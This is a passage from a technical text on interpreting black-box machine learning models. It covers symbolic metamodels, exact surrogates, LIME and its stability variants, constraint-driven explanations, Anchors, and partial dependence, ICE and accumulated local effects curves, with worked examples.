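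The main audit examined COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The surrogate of the score and the model of the outcomes showed similar effects for previous offences but different effects for race. The score rated African Americans as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes suggested, though Tan and colleagues note that the outcomes may reflect historical discrimination. The score also rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk when their risk appeared to be the highest of any age, but people aged 18 to 20 made up only 3 percent of the data.

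The surrogate can show a race effect even if COMPAS does not take race as an input, because the score may use something that correlates with race and is missing from the records. Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs. If the score relied on a missing input that also helps to predict outcomes, both additive models should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. They found this pattern and concluded that the COMPAS records probably lacked at least one important input. The Chicago data, by contrast, included every input the score used, which may be why the surrogate correctly left out race.

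### Symbolic metamodels

A formula can describe a curved relationship in one line where a tree would need many steps. The traditional way to find one is symbolic regression, which searches for a combination of building blocks that fits, drawing them from a fixed list such as addition, multiplication and sine. *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2019) instead uses building blocks that can change from one kind of function into another during fitting.

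They start from a theorem that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1957. It states that any continuous function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, has the form

g(x) = Σᵢ Gᵢ( Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(xⱼ) )

where every Gᵢ and hᵢⱼ is a continuous function of one variable and i takes 2d + 1 values. The problem of finding a function of many variables becomes one of finding many functions of one variable. But with ten inputs, the full form contains 21 outer functions and 210 inner ones. In practice, Alaa and van der Schaar therefore use a much shorter form:

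g(x) = Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ)

The theorem doesn't guarantee that this shorter form can match every continuous function, but it can match the test function. If u1 and u2 are the two inputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the test function becomes

1 − 2·u1 − 4·u2 + 8·u1·u2

This formula returns the same four outputs as before, though its coefficients are different. u2 lowers the output only when u1 is less than 0.5, although the −4 might suggest that it always does. A reader of such a formula has to know what zero means for each input.

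The building blocks are Meijer G-functions. Each is an integral over products and ratios of the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. One of the simplest has a single adjustable parameter b:

(1/2πi) ∫ Γ(b − s)·xˢ ds = xᵇ·e⁻ˣ

At b = 0 this is e⁻ˣ, and at b = 1 it is x·e⁻ˣ. b can also take any value in between, so gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts parameters to reduce the loss, can move smoothly from one function to the other. Versions with more parameters include log(1 + x), the cosine, the arctangent and Bessel functions, which describe waves in round objects such as drums.

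To fit the formula, the algorithm draws inputs uniformly at random, queries the model and adjusts the parameters by gradient descent. The user chooses in advance which kinds of expression are acceptable, for example only polynomials. If the fitted function isn't one of those kinds, the algorithm tries nearby parameter values, and if that fails, it substitutes a polynomial. As in the credit card example, a formula fitted to uniform queries can match the model well overall but poorly where the real cases lie.

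Alaa and van der Schaar first tested the method on known functions of one variable. For e⁻³ˣ it returned

x^0.000004 · e^(−2.99x)

The first factor is almost exactly 1 for nearly all x between 0 and 1, so the method recovered the correct form, with an R² of 0.999. When restricted to polynomials, it returned −x³ + 2.5·(x² − x) + 1, with an R² of 0.995. The scores are nearly identical, but at x = 2, outside the queried range, the polynomial gives −2 and the true value is about 0.002. R² on the tested range is therefore weak evidence that a formula has the right form.

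Differentiating the formula gives attributions. For the test function, the derivative with respect to x1 is 1 + 2·x2, which gives the same local coefficients as before, 3 near (1, 1) and −1 near (1, −1). The derivative with respect to x2 is 2·x1. Differentiating with respect to both inputs gives 2, the strength of the interaction. Alaa and van der Schaar also trained networks with 200 hidden units on artificial data with ten inputs, where they knew which inputs mattered. Rankings derived from the formulas were competitive with those of L2X, a method designed to rank inputs.

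Their medical example uses XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, not a neural network. They trained it on data from 2,000 breast cancer patients to predict death within five years, then converted it into an equation because clinical guidelines require such models to be transparent equations. The XGBoost model scored 0.833 on a standard measure of how well a model separates patients who die from those who survive (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). PREDICT, a widely used risk equation, scored 0.762. Neither score measures how closely the new equation matches the XGBoost model.

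### Shorter formulas and more familiar functions

With ten inputs, the form that Alaa and van der Schaar use has 55 terms, ten for single inputs and 45 for pairs. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zame and colleagues, 2020) introduced Symbolic Pursuit to produce shorter formulas. It passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a G-function, choosing the weights and the function to match f as closely as possible. It then fits a second term of the same kind to the remaining error, readjusts the first, and continues adding terms this way until the error is small enough. The analyst can stop early to keep the formula short.

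Crabbe and colleagues tested the method on five data sets and two kinds of model, one of them a neural network, with five random splits of the data for each combination. Of the 50 formulas, 48 had at most three terms. For the neural networks, the average R² between formula and network ranged from 0.952 to 0.988. One of the networks predicted wine quality poorly, with an R² of 0.179 against the true ratings, and its formulas copied it accurately enough to average 0.179 too. The number of terms varied between splits. For one model of concrete strength, the five formulas had 3, 5, 3, 1 and 5 terms. The model was retrained for each split, so some of this variation may come from differences between the trained models.

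A short formula can still be unreadable. In a worked example by Crabbe and colleagues, the formula for a network trained on wine data had two terms, but neither reduced to familiar functions. They extracted the important inputs and interactions by approximating the formula with simple polynomials near a particular wine. This weakens the case for a global formula, because the reader ends up with a local explanation. Crabbe and colleagues argue that unfamiliar functions don't necessarily prevent understanding, but accept that some practitioners are unlikely to consider them interpretable. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* also doubted that combinations of Bessel functions would help most practitioners, and asked for a systematic way to trade simplicity against accuracy. Another reviewer asked how much the results varied between runs.

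Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, make a stronger version of this objection. Most familiar functions are special cases of G-functions, but gradient descent will almost never find one of these cases exactly. They therefore use a short list of ordinary functions instead: cubic polynomials, exponentials, sines, logarithms and a simple fraction. Their method, a form of genetic programming, generates many random formulas from these functions, adjusts the constants in each by gradient descent and keeps those that fit best. It then creates new formulas by swapping parts between the ones it kept or changing parts at random, and repeats the cycle. An optional penalty on the number of functions in a formula plays the role of λ·C(g).

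They also argue that the earlier methods can't represent some simple functions. The form in Alaa and van der Schaar's method can't produce x1·x2·x3, which is correct, because each of its terms involves at most two inputs. Their claim that Symbolic Pursuit can't represent x1·x2 is too strong. Vaughan and colleagues point out that a product is a difference of two squares, for example

x1·x2 = ¼·(x1 + x2)² − ¼·(x1 − x2)²

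and each square is a function of a weighted sum. Symbolic Pursuit replaces negative sums with zero, so it needs separate terms for x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, but three terms are enough. However, Abroshan and colleagues are right that a reader may not recognise an interaction in this form. When Vaughan and colleagues trained a network of this type on data containing a product of two inputs, it did use two parabolas to represent the product.

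On four functions of two variables, the formulas from Abroshan and colleagues' method had R² values between 0.895 and 0.996. Symbolic Pursuit was close behind on three of them and slightly ahead on the fourth, with values between 0.878 and 0.978. Alaa and van der Schaar's method scored 0.273 on one function and below zero on the other three. The negative values suggest that the fitting itself failed and not only that the form was too narrow. For the function e^(−3·x0 + x1), the new method returned

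0.854 · exp( −2.438·sin(1.371·x0 − 0.0318) + 0.684·x1 / (0.016·x1² + 0.204·x1 + 0.426) )

The exponential is correct, but inside it a sine and a fraction replace a simple weighted sum. Every part of the formula is familiar, and R² is 0.996, yet a literal reader would believe that the output rises and falls periodically with x0. With x1 = 0 and x0 = 2, the formula gives 0.31, while the true value is about 0.002.

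Using ordinary functions also saves time, because computing a single G-function takes one to four seconds. For a neural network trained on yacht data, Symbolic Pursuit took 215 minutes and the new method took 45. The resulting formulas matched the network with an average R² of 0.993. Abroshan and colleagues warn that symbolic methods are unsuitable for inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

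On the yacht data, the formulas predicted the true values about as well as the network did, with an R² of 0.709 for the formulas and 0.703 for the network. An analyst might then use the formula instead of the network, or fit one directly to the data. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin similarly recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions rather than explaining black boxes. Abroshan and colleagues argue for querying the network anyway, because the user may want to know how that particular network works and the training data may not be available.

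### Exact agreement and its cost

How large a surrogate has to be depends on the form it is written in. For example, if a network returns the product of ten inputs, each +1 or −1, the formula is a single product, but an exact tree needs all 1,024 leaves. A leaf that doesn't specify every input covers equal numbers of +1 and −1 outputs, so it can only predict their average, 0. Trees have the advantage when outputs jump at a threshold, such as when a model rejects every applicant below a certain income. Crabbe and colleagues acknowledge that their smooth formulas may not suit such models.

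An exact surrogate returns the same output as f for every allowed input. For binary inputs, a full table of outputs is an exact surrogate, but it explains little and is far too long when there are 30 inputs. For continuous inputs, no finite number of queries can establish exact agreement without further assumptions about f.

Access to the weights changes this. The small networks A and B from earlier have units that are simple enough to rewrite exactly. As long as both inputs lie between −1 and 1, network A is

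- 3·x1 + 2·x2 − 2 if x1 + x2 is at least 0
- −x1 − 2·x2 − 2 otherwise

and network B is

- −x1 + 2·x2 + 2 if x1 is at least x2
- 3·x1 − 2·x2 + 2 otherwise

Writing each network as a tree with one question and two linear formulas makes the difference between the networks easy to see. The same approach works in principle for any network built from such units. Each unit is either active or outputs zero, and for any fixed pattern of active units, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. But a network with 200 units has 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10⁶⁰. Many can't occur, but the rest can still be far too many for anyone to read.

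Analysts can also use the weights to check a surrogate without building an exact one. They search for the input where f and g differ most, which is an optimisation problem. For network A and the surrogate x1 + 2·x1·x2, the largest difference is 2, at the midpoint (0, 0). A largest difference of zero would prove the two equivalent.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys exact methods for problems like these, including compressing a model without changing its behaviour. Many of these problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. But solvers for one common class of them have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, because of better algorithms and hardware.

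Similar solvers can find the best surrogate of a given size, even if that surrogate isn't exact. Choosing which few inputs to include in a weighted sum is NP-hard, but Vidal and Ferry report that a recent algorithm handles it with up to 100,000 inputs and thousands of cases. They note that greedy tree-building is a shortcut, and that on small problems analysts can compare its results with the true optimum. In the earlier example with a penalty of 1.5 per leaf, an exact search would find the four-leaf tree that the greedy algorithm missed.

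## Surrogates for a single prediction

A surrogate that matches a network everywhere can be too large to read, but a rejected applicant needs an explanation of only one prediction. Near that case, the network may behave much more simply, as the test function is almost a weighted sum near (1, 1). The best-known method that uses this is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

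### How LIME works

1. Divide the case into parts that people understand. In a text, the parts are words. In an image, they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In a table, they are the values of the inputs. LIME describes each version of the case by a list z′ with a 1 for every part that is present and a 0 for every part that is absent, so the original case is a list of ones.

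2. Perturb the case. LIME switches off random selections of parts, for example by deleting words or turning patches grey.

3. Query the network. LIME turns each list z′ back into a complete input z and records f(z). If the network classifies cases, f(z) is the probability of one class. Networks that write text need an extra step to turn their answers into numbers.

4. Weight the samples by closeness. A sample at distance D from the original case x gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weights fall as the distance grows.

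5. Fit a short weighted sum. LIME selects at most K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then finds their coefficients by least squares.

The surrogate g minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where Ω(g) penalises complexity. Here it is zero for up to K non-zero coefficients and infinite beyond that. Apart from the weights π(z), this is the same trade-off between error and complexity as for a global surrogate. Kernel SHAP fits a similar weighted sum but takes its weights from game theory.

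### What the coefficients mean

For an image, a coefficient estimates how much the probability of a class rises when a patch is visible instead of grey. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the predictions of Google's Inception network for a photograph containing an acoustic guitar, to which the network assigned "electric guitar" with probability 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" with probability 0.24. The patches that counted towards "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. But patches can't represent some reasons for a prediction, such as a sepia tone that leads a network to classify photographs as retro.

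For tabular data, LIME by default divides each numerical input into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the training cases. The coefficient for income then compares the applicant's income range with the other three combined, rather than giving the effect of an extra euro. If an analyst runs LIME without the ranges, each coefficient gives the change in the output per standard deviation of the input.

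For a text, a coefficient shows how much a word counts towards a class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94 percent of the test posts. In one explanation, LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99 percent of the posts containing "Posting" were about atheism. On religious and atheist websites, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 percent.

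To check LIME's explanations against known answers, its developers applied it to models that people can read. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words for any product review. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90 percent of those words. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. The test didn't measure whether LIME's coefficients were the right size.

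Another experiment used a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. After seeing ten of its predictions, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students answered the same questions twice, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change.

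### The choice of neighbourhood

LIME's coefficients depend on how much weight distant samples get. To see this for the test function at (1, 1), suppose the analyst queries all four corners. Each input that keeps its value contributes a factor of p to a corner's weight, and each input that flips contributes 1 − p. The weights are p² for (1, 1), p(1 − p) for each corner with one flipped input, and (1 − p)² for (−1, −1). LIME's kernel gives the same relative weights if D² is the number of flipped inputs and

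(1 − p)/p = e^(−1/σ²)

An extremely wide kernel therefore corresponds to p = 0.5, and a narrow one to p near 1.

The weighted average of each input is m = 2p − 1. The product in the test function can be written as

x1·x2 = m·x1 + m·x2 − m² + (x1 − m)(x2 − m)

Under these weights, the last term averages zero and is uncorrelated with either input, so the best weighted sum leaves it out. The surrogate is

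g = (1 + 2m)·x1 + 2m·x2 − 2m²

| p | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Weighted R² |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 2.96 | 1.96 | 0.99 |

At p = 0.5, LIME returns the best global weighted sum, in which x2 has no effect. As p approaches 1, the coefficients approach 3 and 2. (LIME's coding of 1 for present and 0 for absent would double them to 6 and 4, which is how far the output falls when x1 or x2 alone flips.)

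The right neighbourhood width depends on the question, even though the narrow neighbourhood gives a higher R². At p = 0.99, the corner (−1, −1) has a weight of only 0.0001, so a large error there barely affects R². The surrogate predicts about −6.8 at that corner, while f returns 1. A narrow neighbourhood suits an applicant who wants to know what one small change would do, and a wider one suits a question about larger changes, so an explanation is incomplete without the width used.

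At some neighbourhood widths, an input that affects the output can even drop out of the explanation. At (1, −1), the coefficient of x1 is 1 − 2m, which falls from 1 to −1 as the neighbourhood narrows. At p = 0.75 the coefficient is zero, so the explanation gives x1 no weight, although flipping x1 would change the output by 2.

### What theory shows about the coefficients

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found that LIME for tables can hide an input in this way even when the model is a simple weighted sum. They worked out the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. For a model a1·x1 + a2·x2 + …, the coefficient of input j is

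aj × (average of xj inside the case's range − average of xj outside it)

with both averages weighted by closeness. An input that the model ignores has aj = 0, so with enough samples its coefficient is close to zero. But the difference in brackets depends on the kernel width and on where the case lies in its range.

In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, the model was 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight further inputs that had no effect. LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, although both inputs affect the model equally strongly. When they changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of x2 dropped to zero. A coefficient becomes zero when the weighted average of the samples falls exactly in the middle of the case's range, because the values above and below the range then balance out. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients. They also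 showed that the surrogate's prediction for the case itself generally has an error that more samples don't remove.

Their second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), extends the analysis to other kinds of model. It shows that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that, like decision trees, divide the input space into regions and predict a constant in each. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that LIME is linear in the model when there are many samples, so the explanation of a model that averages two others is the average of their explanations. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for smooth models, a patch's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. A pixel's integrated gradient adds up the model's sensitivity to that pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one.

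### When repeated runs disagree

All these results describe LIME with a large number of samples. With fewer, chance affects the coefficients. If a text has ten words and LIME keeps or deletes each with equal probability, about one of 1,000 samples will be the full text and about ten will be missing exactly one word. A narrow kernel gives almost all the weight to these few samples, and the next run will draw different ones.

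*GLIME* (2023) gives a number of samples that is enough for the coefficients to settle. This number grows in proportion to d⁵·2⁴ᵈ·e^(4/σ²), where d is the number of parts and σ is the kernel width. Each additional part therefore multiplies it by more than 16, and a narrower kernel also increases it. This is a worst-case guarantee, so far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes running LIME several times on the same case and computing two scores from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the share of selected inputs that two runs have in common, averaged over every pair of runs. If three runs select income and debt, income and age, and income and debt again, the shares are a half, a half and one, so the index is 67. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often the 95 percent confidence intervals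 for the same input's coefficient overlap between different runs.

They tested the indices on a loan model they had trained on data from Italian financial institutions, and ran each explanation ten times. Depending on the kernel width and regression settings, the explanation for the same applicant was either consistent or very different from run to run. When the model used 100 inputs instead of 20, LIME could no longer separate the important ones from the rest. With so many inputs, all the samples are about equally far from the case, so the kernel can't pick out the near ones.

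An explanation can score high on both indices and still be wrong, as Visani and colleagues acknowledge, because LIME can return the same poor approximation every time. Imprecise coefficients can also score well on the second index because wide confidence intervals overlap easily.

Narrowing the kernel usually improves the fit but makes repeated runs less consistent. To balance the two, *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) lets the analyst set a minimum R² and then searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. For the test function at (1, 1), a minimum of 0.9 gives p = 0.92 and coefficients of about 2.7 and 1.7, while a minimum of 0.6 gives coefficients of about 1.9 and 0.9. The analyst still has to choose the minimum R², but it is easier to interpret than a kernel width.

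OptiLIME was applied, with a minimum of 0.9, to a model of the risk of death trained on health data from 14,407 people. An extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. The model was less linear near the younger person, so the search returned a narrower kernel, and the stability scores were low. Each explanation took about two minutes on a laptop.

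They also recommend turning off LIME's default ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. The penalty is meant for noisy data, but the network's outputs contain no noise. With a narrow kernel, the samples' weights are so small that the penalty dominates the fit.

Other methods change how LIME finds its neighbourhood. DLIME replaces random samples with recorded cases selected by clustering. This makes every run identical, but Visani and colleagues warn that the fit may be poor where there are few recorded cases. MeLIME generates new cases but adapts them to the data, which also makes unrealistic inputs less of a problem. Visani's doctoral thesis, *Meaningful Insights* (2023), describes GLEAMS, which divides the input space into regions and fits a single surrogate for both local and global explanations, instead of a new one for each case.

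### Neural decision trees as local surrogates

A weighted sum may fit badly no matter how the analyst chooses the samples. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a neural decision tree. The method first fits an ordinary decision tree to the weighted samples, then rewrites it as a small neural network with one unit for each question in the first layer and one for each leaf in the second. Finally, it replaces the yes-or-no answers with a smooth function and adjusts all the questions and leaves together by gradient descent, whereas a greedy tree algorithm never revises its earlier questions.

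They explained neural networks with four hidden layers on eight data sets. Fidelity is the average R² on perturbed samples. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the coefficients or importances from repeated runs, where 1 means that their proportions are the same in every run.

| Data set | Fidelity, weighted sum | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Consistency, weighted sum | Consistency, neural tree |
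|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
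| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight data sets, and the weighted sum was best on Ames housing. The weighted sum's low scores are more worrying than its instability. On California housing, repeated runs produced almost the same explanation, but its R² was only 0.297. These results suggest that LIME isn't always unstable, although cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest coefficients and can miss changes in the smaller ones.

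Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the neural tree's lower consistency isn't a defect, since varied explanations give a better chance of finding a faithful one, but this is little help to an analyst who runs the method once. They also say that readers can still trace a path through the tree. With smooth answers, however, every leaf contributes to every prediction, so one path describes the surrogate only approximately.

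### Explanations under constraints

An analyst can also keep the weighted sum and restrict the region it describes. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) introduces CLIME, a tool that lets the user define this region with logical constraints. For the test function, the constraint x2 = 1 leaves only 3·x1 and x2 = −1 leaves only −x1, so a weighted sum is exact in either region.

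CLIME describes each case with yes-or-no facts, as LIME does, and the user combines these facts with "and", "or" and "not" to form rules that the cases must satisfy. Drawing random cases and discarding those that break the rules could take too long if few cases satisfy them. CLIME therefore uses samplers, built on solvers for logical formulas, that select each permitted combination with equal or almost equal probability. Like LIME, it then queries the model and fits a short weighted sum.

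Next, CLIME estimates the surrogate's fidelity, here the share of all permitted combinations for which the surrogate and the model choose the same class. Checking every combination is usually impossible, but a random sample gives an estimate with a guarantee. If ρ is the true fidelity and r is the estimate, then

Pr[(1 − ε)·ρ ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)·ρ] ≥ 1 − δ

The user chooses the tolerance ε, the permitted chance of failure δ, and a minimum fidelity. A quick first test rejects surrogates that are clearly below that minimum. With a minimum of 0.8 and both ε and δ at 0.05, this test needs about 1,750 samples, regardless of the number of inputs. On 150 test problems, the estimation was on average 7.5 times faster than an existing method with the same guarantee, and unlike that method, it needs only to query the model.

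Shrotri and colleagues demonstrated CLIME on random forests that predict whether a bank's client will open a term deposit. They started with rules that keep the data consistent. For example, if the bank has never contacted a client, the time since the last contact must be undefined and the outcome of that contact unknown. Another rule required students to be unmarried and under 35. This would also exclude some real students, so the user's rules need checking too.

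For clients whom the bank had never contacted, the average fidelity was 0.90 without constraints and 0.89 with the consistency rules. Adding the constraint that the bank had never contacted the client raised it to 0.98. Without constraints, the five most frequent inputs in the explanations included the number of previous contacts, the time since the last one and its outcome, none of which can vary among these clients. With the constraints, these three never appeared, and the most frequent inputs were age, type of contact, call duration, personal loans and month.

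In a second example, the models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Fidelity was only 0.68 for men without a college degree, but it rose to 0.98 when Shrotri and colleagues restricted the region to those men with no recorded capital gains or losses. The guarantee applies only to the region the user chose. Agreement on the class is also a lenient measure, because if a model gives nearly everyone in a region the same answer, a surrogate that always gives that answer scores highly.

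Constraints can also expose a model built to deceive LIME by using race for realistic cases and a harmless input for artificial ones. In a test on data about reoffending, LIME ranked the harmless input first in all 200 explanations. Shrotri and colleagues then limited how many inputs in the artificial cases could differ from the three recorded cases nearest to the case being explained. With at most two differences, race ranked first in 60 percent of explanations. With five or more, the harmless input almost always ranked first. For a model not built to deceive, the results hardly changed with the number of differences, so a large change can be a warning sign.

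### Rules instead of coefficients

Anchors, a later method by the three researchers who developed LIME, searches for a suitable region itself. It returns an if-then rule, such as "if income is below 20,000 and debts are above 10,000, the network rejects the applicant". The rule's precision is how often sampled cases that meet its conditions get the same prediction as the original case. Its coverage is the share of all cases it applies to. Among rules with high precision, the method looks for one with high coverage.

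Suppose an analyst wants to explain the approval at (1, 1) by the earlier network, which approves applicants at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If all four inputs are equally common, the rule "x1 = 1" covers half of them, but the network approves only half of those, so the rule's precision is 50 percent. Adding "x2 = 1" raises the precision to 100 percent and lowers the coverage to 25 percent. Unlike a list of coefficients, the rule includes the conditions under which it applies, and it captures the interaction between x1 and x2. But it doesn't show how close a case is to a different decision, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that rules are harder to use for models with complex outputs.

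The precision also depends on how the analyst samples. With the weights from the earlier example and p = 0.75, x2 keeps its value in three quarters of the weighted samples, so the rule "x1 = 1" has a precision of 75 percent instead of 50. An analyst who requires 70 percent would accept the rule and conclude that x2 doesn't matter for the approval, even though flipping x2 alone changes the approval to a rejection.

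## Curves that show the effect of one input

A surrogate has to cover every input that matters for the prediction. If a bank only wants to know how its network's estimate changes with income, an analyst can query the network and plot the relationship as a curve (a summary characteristic) without fitting a surrogate.

### Partial dependence

The statistician Jerome Friedman brought the most common of these curves, partial dependence, into machine learning with *Greedy function approximation* (2001). An analyst who wants the curve for income can follow the steps in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018):

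1. Take the recorded applicants, set everyone's income to the same value, such as 20,000, and leave their other inputs unchanged.
2. Query the network on all these altered applicants.
3. Average the outputs. This gives one point on the curve.
4. Repeat for other incomes.

At a value v, the curve is

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, cᵢ)

where cᵢ stands for the other inputs of applicant i. This is marginal sampling, so it includes combinations of income and loan that never occur. Each point costs one query per applicant, and with many records Greenwell and colleagues suggest computing points only at certain quantiles of the input, such as its deciles.

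Suppose the inputs of the test function are independent and each averages 0. Setting x1 to v and averaging v + 2·v·x2 gives v, so the curve for x1 is a straight line with slope 1. Setting x2 to v and averaging x1 + 2·v·x1 gives 0 for every v, so the curve for x2 is flat.

Friedman considered partial dependence a useful summary when an input's effect doesn't depend too strongly on the other inputs. He considered it a complete description when the function is a sum or product of two parts, one containing only that input and the other only the remaining inputs. The test function, x1·(1 + 2·x2), is such a product, but its curve for x2 is flat because partial dependence multiplies 1 + 2·x2 by the average of x1, which is zero.

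The same problem affects scores that analysts compute from the curve. Greenwell and colleagues measure an input's importance by the standard deviation of the points on its curve, because they take a flat curve to mean that the input has little influence. In a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, overall quality, neighbourhood and living area were the top three inputs by both this score and the model's own importance measure. But for the test function, the score would give x2 an importance of zero.

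### One curve for each case

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, left out the averaging and drew a separate line for each case. They named these lines individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. For x2 in the test function, there are two:

- 1 + 2·x2 for cases with x1 = 1
- −1 − 2·x2 for cases with x1 = −1

The individual curves have slopes of +2 and −2, and their average is zero at every value of x2. A flat partial dependence curve therefore doesn't show that the network ignores an input. Flat individual curves are much better evidence that it does, although they too cover only the combinations of input values the analyst tested.

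If the individual curves are parallel, the input doesn't interact with the others. This is easier to see when all the curves start at the same height, so Goldstein and colleagues also plot a centred version, in which they subtract from each curve its value at a chosen point, such as the input's lowest recorded value.

One application of the method used data from a clinical trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The model, an ensemble of decision trees, predicted each patient's depression score after 15 weeks. The partial dependence curve was flat, so the model predicted no average difference between the treatments. But switching individual patients from therapy to the drug changed their predicted scores by −3 to +3 points, a spread of almost a fifth of the range of the observed scores. The model generally predicted better results with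 therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

These differences exist in the model, but a flexible model can fit interactions that are only noise. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone. They shuffled its errors to create 19 artificial data sets, retrained the original kind of model on each, and drew the curves again. A viewer has a 5 percent chance of picking the real plot out of the 20 by luck. Goldstein and colleagues judged the real plot to be clearly identifiable.

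Individual curves also revealed a fault in a small neural network that Goldstein and colleagues had trained to predict tasters' ratings of about 5,000 white Portuguese wines from 11 chemical measurements. The partial dependence curve for pH rose in a straight line, so higher pH seemed to mean better ratings. For many wines low in alcohol, however, the individual curves fell at first and rose only at higher pH. Goldstein and colleagues marked each wine's actual pH on its curve, and no marks fell on the rising stretch. They concluded that the network was extrapolating there, probably from the upward trend among wines with more alcohol. A winemaker using the network to adjust the pH of a low-alcohol wine could therefore have expected an improvement that the data did not support.

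The 20-plot test was less conclusive for the wines, giving only modest evidence that the effect of pH depends on a wine's other properties.

### Accumulated local effects

Individual curves don't solve the problem of correlated inputs, since most of their points are still artificial cases. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and spread evenly between −1 and 1. When both are −0.75, a small increase in x1 lowers the output. But the partial dependence curve for x1 averages over all values of x2, so it is still a straight line with slope 1, which is the wrong direction for every recorded case in this part of the range.

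Conditional sampling avoids the artificial combinations and gives the curve x1 + 2·x1² for x1 and the same curve for x2. Friedman had already rejected this conditional average as a measure of an input's effect because it also includes the effects of correlated inputs.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as a solution. Apley and Zhu published a later version in 2020. The method averages changes in the output instead of the outputs themselves:

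1. Cut the range of x1 into narrow intervals, usually with the same number of cases in each.
2. Query each case in an interval twice, once with x1 at the upper end of the interval and once at the lower end, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains v, then shift the whole curve so that it averages zero over the cases.

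As a formula,

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to v, and the inner sum runs over the nₖ cases in interval k, which extends from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. Each case keeps its own x2 in both queries, so anything that x2 contributes separately cancels in the difference.

Four intervals are enough to calculate the curve for the test function:

| Interval of x1 | Average x2 | Average change in output | Running total |
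|---|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 to −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| −0.5 to 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |

At the upper end of each interval, the running total equals x1 + x1². The average of this over all cases is 1/3, so the final curve is x1 + x1² − 1/3. The three curves for x1 answer different questions:

| Curve | Formula | Change from x1 = −1 to −0.5 | Question |
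|---|---|---:|---|
| Partial dependence | x1 | +0.5 | What would the average output be if every case had this x1? |
| Conditional average | x1 + 2·x1² | −1 | What is the average output for the cases that do have this x1? |
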